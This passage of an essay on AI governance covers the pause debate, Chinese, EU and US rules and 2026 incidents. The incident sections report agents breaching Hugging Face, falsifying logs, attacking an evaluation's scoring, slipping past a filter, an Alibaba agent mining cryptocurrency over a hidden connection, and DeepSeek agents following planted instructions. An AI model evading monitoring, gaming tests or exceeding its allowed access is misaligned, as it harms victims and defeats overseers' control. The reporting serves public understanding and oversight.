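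Somin's comparison with tax havens is also weaker than it was, because the European Union, Britain and Japan have since introduced the minimum tax he criticised, without a world government forcing them to. But the United States has not, and an AI treaty without the United States would be nearly useless.

Barnett himself gives examples of bans that have lasted without a world government. Since 1963 a treaty has banned nuclear tests above ground, and many countries prohibit human cloning. These examples show that governments can maintain a ban for decades when the temptation to cheat is moderate, but not that a ban on AI would last, because neither requires anyone to give up enormous wealth.

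One reader argues in a reply to the essay that a pause would raise the risk of global totalitarianism only slightly, because people and governments would abandon the pause before they accepted a police state. The reader also argues that a temporary pause could bring most of the benefits. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a wider debate about pausing AI, describes a pause without a world state. Participating governments would monitor powerful chips at home and stop exporting them to countries that refused to join.

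Barnett answers that temporary bans often become permanent. Germany's shutdown of its older reactors after Fukushima was meant to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close all the country's reactors. An AI pause might also become permanent, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe, and a government that ended the pause would take the blame for any accident. He put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10 to 50 per cent. *AI pause will likely backfire* rejects even a pause that governments could enforce, because enforcing it would create too great a risk of permanent global tyranny.

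The German example shows that a ban can last longer than planned, but not that it leads to tyranny. Germany closed its reactors under an elected government that voters could have replaced. A treaty could also end after five years unless every major member voted to renew it. That would reduce the danger of a permanent authority, but it would also let any major member restart the AI race by voting against renewal.

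Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he found the evidence for this weak. His 2023 argument relied partly on how well GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality, which doesn't show much about whether far more capable systems will act on it. The case for a short treaty doesn't depend on the answer. While dangerous AI still requires thousands of specialised chips, a few governments can restrict it by monitoring large data centres and chip factories. If it ever requires only a few ordinary computers, such a treaty won't be enough, and a world government that tried to enforce a ban would have to monitor almost everyone.

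## How democratic and authoritarian states have governed AI so far

No government has yet tried to enforce a ban of that kind, and no world government exists. Governments have only a few years of experience with ordinary AI regulation, mostly of systems that people can still switch off. China and the United States matter most because their companies build nearly all of the most capable AI. The European Union builds little of it but has the most detailed AI law.

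Five questions show how well each of them could notice a faulty system and stop it:

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a developer? | Regulators and the party | The European Commission, within the EU market | Mainly the company itself |
| What must developers disclose? | Filings to regulators, labels for users | Technical documents to regulators, a summary of training data to the public | Safety plans and some incidents, under state law |
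| Who tests independently? | Bodies that the state approves, and anyone who downloads an open model | Outside evaluators and the Commission's experts | Government and non-profit testers, if the company agrees |
| What happens after a failure? | A report to the authorities, who decide what to publish | A report within days, and possibly a large fine | Press coverage, lawsuits and official inquiries |
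| How quickly do rules change? | Within months | Over several years | In about a year in the states, sometimes overnight in the White House |

### Whom do China's rules protect?

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has required companies to register certain algorithms since March 2022. Large platforms must file details of any recommendation system that could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization", together with their own assessment of it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that companies must update the filing when the system changes, and that a major update can trigger a security review. The first filings the regulator publicised came from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

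The Chinese government therefore has information about its companies' AI systems that the US government mostly lacks about American ones. But the rules require registration based on a system's influence on public opinion, which is a poor guide to other dangers. An AI that helped a single laboratory design viruses would have no public audience, so the rules would not cover it.

China's rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or video, took effect in August 2023. They ban output that incites people to overthrow the state, and output that discriminates or invades privacy. A 2024 technical standard breaks these bans down into 31 specific risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", nine are kinds of discrimination, and most of the rest concern business misconduct and individual rights. A company has to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the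 model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent. Some of these are about China's political system, so a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail.

Other Chinese rules mainly protect the public. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, and on 15 July 2026 China began to regulate services that imitate human companions. A December 2025 draft of the companion rules would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the rules. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, has similar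 aims and requires break reminders every three hours for children. The main difference is that an injured Californian can sue the company without waiting for an official to act.

Some rules protect both the public and the party. Identity checks on people who make fake videos with AI help the police find fraudsters, and help them just as much to find people who have mocked the leadership.

Chinese regulators listen to some critics. Their draft rules for generative AI, published in April 2023, would have required all output to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. Companies and scholars objected, and the final rules, published three months later, required only effective measures to improve accuracy. The change was fast and sensible. But these critics were asking for a workable rule, and nobody could have campaigned openly against the ban on criticising the party.

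China's policy on the most serious risks is much vaguer. In September 2025 a national standards committee published a second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warns about AI that escapes human control or helps people build biological weapons. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but sets no detailed duties. The generative-AI rules exempt systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore lose control of a model in its own data centre before the main AI rules applied to it.

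The state could stop such a developer if it wanted to. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* mentions that Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI agent tool, presumably to keep valuable technology out of American hands. This shows that Chinese officials can halt a company's plans when they see a national interest in doing so, but it doesn't show that they would recognise a safety problem in time.

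### Europe's new powers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documents for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk.

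On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice supplies the details. Companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must report a serious cyberattack involving their models within five days of learning about it. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

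The European Commission is better placed than the United States or China to regulate AI impartially, because Europe has few leading developers to protect. American and Chinese companies have to satisfy the Commission if they want European customers. But it can't stop either country from training a dangerous model at home, and a developer could give up the European market rather than comply. The EU AI Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, where secrecy makes mistakes hardest to find.

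Europe's main weakness is slowness. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had to wait over five years for these powers. In July 2026 the EU also postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, the *National Law Review* reported. The delay gives companies time to prepare but leaves people less protected when, for example, an employer uses a faulty AI system to reject job applicants.

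### American states and one president

No general federal law requires an American company to get permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. States have acted before the federal government. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to protect employees who report dangers. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a thousandth of the European maximum in the example above. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

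California's definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. A developer could easily persuade itself that an alarming but harmless escape did not qualify.

The states might also lose some of these powers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Nine months later, according to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Karl Popper wanted institutions that would limit the damage from a bad ruler, whereas Trump's remark amounts to a promise that the ruler will be good. That is closer to a dictator's reasoning than to the usual argument for democracy, though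 US courts and states could still act without his approval.

About two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who could see a company's internal tests would be useful, but the Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company in a close race could stop cooperating just when its safety problems became serious.

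By 20 November Trump was promising "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) links the announcement to growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Midterm voters from both parties had also shown that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. If these pressures changed his mind, democratic feedback worked even on a president who had dismissed the need for rules. But he announced no details, and because he adopted the policy on his own in a press briefing, he could drop it just as quickly.

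### When AI agents got out

In 2026, AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own, entered computers without permission. The most serious case involved Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for download. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke in during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

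| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations publish reports |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry |

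The victim of the attack raised the alarm before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. The outside organisations were METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling them. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. It concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scoring system worked. This finding suggests that other developers should watch for agents that attack the test instead of doing the task.

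The outside reports came roughly six weeks after the attack, while the Soviet Union took years to admit the causes of its accidents. Hawley's inquiry is also significant because he belongs to the president's party. A Chinese legislator who opened a public investigation into a national AI champion would risk much more.

OpenAI's response was less effective at preventing further failures. It resumed its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, another agent in training got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused a much wider range of work on its most capable models. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. The company corrected each known failure within weeks,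 but that speed might have made no difference if one of these agents had been capable enough to resist being shut down.

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents going back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. Its first announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's. Publicity about one breach may lead other companies to search their own records, which would be a benefit of openness, but the timing alone doesn't prove that this happened here.

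The Australian case gives more reason to doubt that democracies find such errors quickly. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The breach involved the Medicare public insurance scheme and happened in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The government learned of it only after a delay, and the case reached a hearing in October. During that delay, officials could not check what the agent had seen or warn people who might be affected. Free elections in Australia and the United States did not shorten the delay, because voters and journalists could not react to a breach they had not been told about.

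Most of this feedback depended on the companies. METR needed access to OpenAI's records, and OpenAI could have refused. OpenAI's managers decided when to stop and restart training. California's rules might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, since it injured nobody. The European code would probably have required a report within five days, if its duties extend to models still being tested, but the attack happened three weeks before the Commission could enforce them. The press and the Senate gave OpenAI reason not to hide or repeat its failure, but nobody outside the company had a clear duty to prevent it.

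### What silence from China means

Chinese developers have made at least one comparable disclosure. In December 2025, researchers at Alibaba and their partners published *Let It Flow*, a technical report on an agent called ROME. During training, the company's cloud firewall flagged unusual traffic from its servers. The researchers found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being instructed to do either.

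Evidently Chinese engineers can report a strange and embarrassing failure, at least when it isn't political and mainly harms their own employer. A report about an AI agent that had hacked a government ministry would be harder to publish.

The Chinese authorities may also know about failures that the public does not. Since November 2025 companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the government, in some cases within an hour, compared with 15 days in California. But the deadline achieves little if the people who have to report expect to be blamed. Anastasopoulos and Lian also point out that local officials may suppress alerts when the leadership demands stability, and that companies selling surveillance systems may overstate how reliable they are.

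We can therefore infer little about how many incidents China has had from the small number of public reports. Suppose five serious incidents occur, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that the outside world hears of none is 59 per cent. If each has a 60 per cent chance of becoming public, as might be true in a freer country, the chance of hearing of none is 1 per cent, so the freer country could look less safe even with the same number of incidents.

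Chinese developers might also have had fewer incidents because their agents are less capable or because they have less computing power to run them. Nobody has made a fair comparison, which would need systems of equal ability doing the same tasks.

Foreigners can make up for some of the secrecy by testing the models themselves, because many leading Chinese models are free to download. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government, reported that agents based on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The testers worked for a rival government, but others could download the same model and repeat the test. Such tests reveal flaws in the released model but not what happened during training. Once people have downloaded a model, no regulator can recall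 every copy.

### Can a company refuse the military?

According to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the US Defense Department began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024. In January 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked to use Claude without restriction for all lawful purposes. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Anthropic refused to allow its use for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons.

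The department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore claimed to oppose much the same things, but they disagreed about whether a private supplier should have the power to enforce the limits.

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government went well beyond choosing another supplier. It also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

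Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March, less than a month after Trump's order. Lin (2026) stated that the department could lawfully stop using Claude and switch to other companies. On 27 August she ruled permanently for Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that she found unlawful retaliation and a denial of due process. The Daily Journal quotes her as writing that national security is "not a blank check" to punish critics.

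The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of courts managing military technology during a war. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the department considered necessary.

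The rulings interpret different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Lin read one law as requiring a hostile motive, while the Washington majority read the other as requiring only a reasonable fear of disruption. The evidence for that fear was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent. The Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own work and that of its contractors, but does not bar the rest of the government from using it.

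The government's side has a good argument. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of essential military AI should not keep control over lawful uses. If soldiers' lives depend on a system, it is dangerous for its makers to be able to change or withhold it. Giving unelected executives a veto over an elected government is also an odd way to defend democracy.

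But a model built to allow every lawful use would carry out orders that soldiers can refuse even when the government's lawyers have approved them. It would be better for Congress to ban the uses that both sides claim to oppose. Elected legislators would then set the limits, which would apply to every supplier, including the one that replaced Anthropic.

The dispute shows that American courts can do a lot to restrain the government, but that they act slowly. They gave Anthropic a hearing, and one overruled the president. In China, national security law obliges companies to assist intelligence work, and the law that allows lawsuits against the government excludes acts of national defence. A Chinese company would have almost no chance of winning such a case, and bringing one would be reckless.

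The American case was still unfinished nine months after Trump's order. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows almost fivefold in nine, so the judges may end up deciding rules for a system that the military has already replaced.

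### Washington and Beijing start talking

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. TAG24 quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". This was an easy first goal because neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have such models, and agreeing on it didn't limit either government's own plans. By September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges on AI within the two countries' trade talks.

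After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is harmless for now but could cause trouble if the two sides ever had to decide which systems an agreement covered.

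Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that they would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the incident channel. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. His words may matter more inside China than a similar statement by Trump would in the United States, because Chinese officials look to their leader for priorities.

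After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this did not appear in any written statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. A person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is "involved", so the phrase could permit almost anything. Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons was narrower and therefore clearer.

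Rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. The leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

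The incident channel is probably the most useful result so far, because it could help even if the two countries kept racing. If an American agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might prevent China from treating it as an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system that made its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. The Hugging Face attack would be a good test of any threshold, since it injured nobody but involved hundreds of agents that their developer had failed to contain.

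Both governments would have trouble using the channel. An American official can't report an incident that a company has not disclosed, and the Australian case shows that disclosure can take a long time. A Chinese official may hear about an incident sooner but need permission to report it from superiors who would rather fix the problem quietly. Each side would also worry that an honest report would reveal how advanced its systems were, or give the other an excuse for new restrictions.
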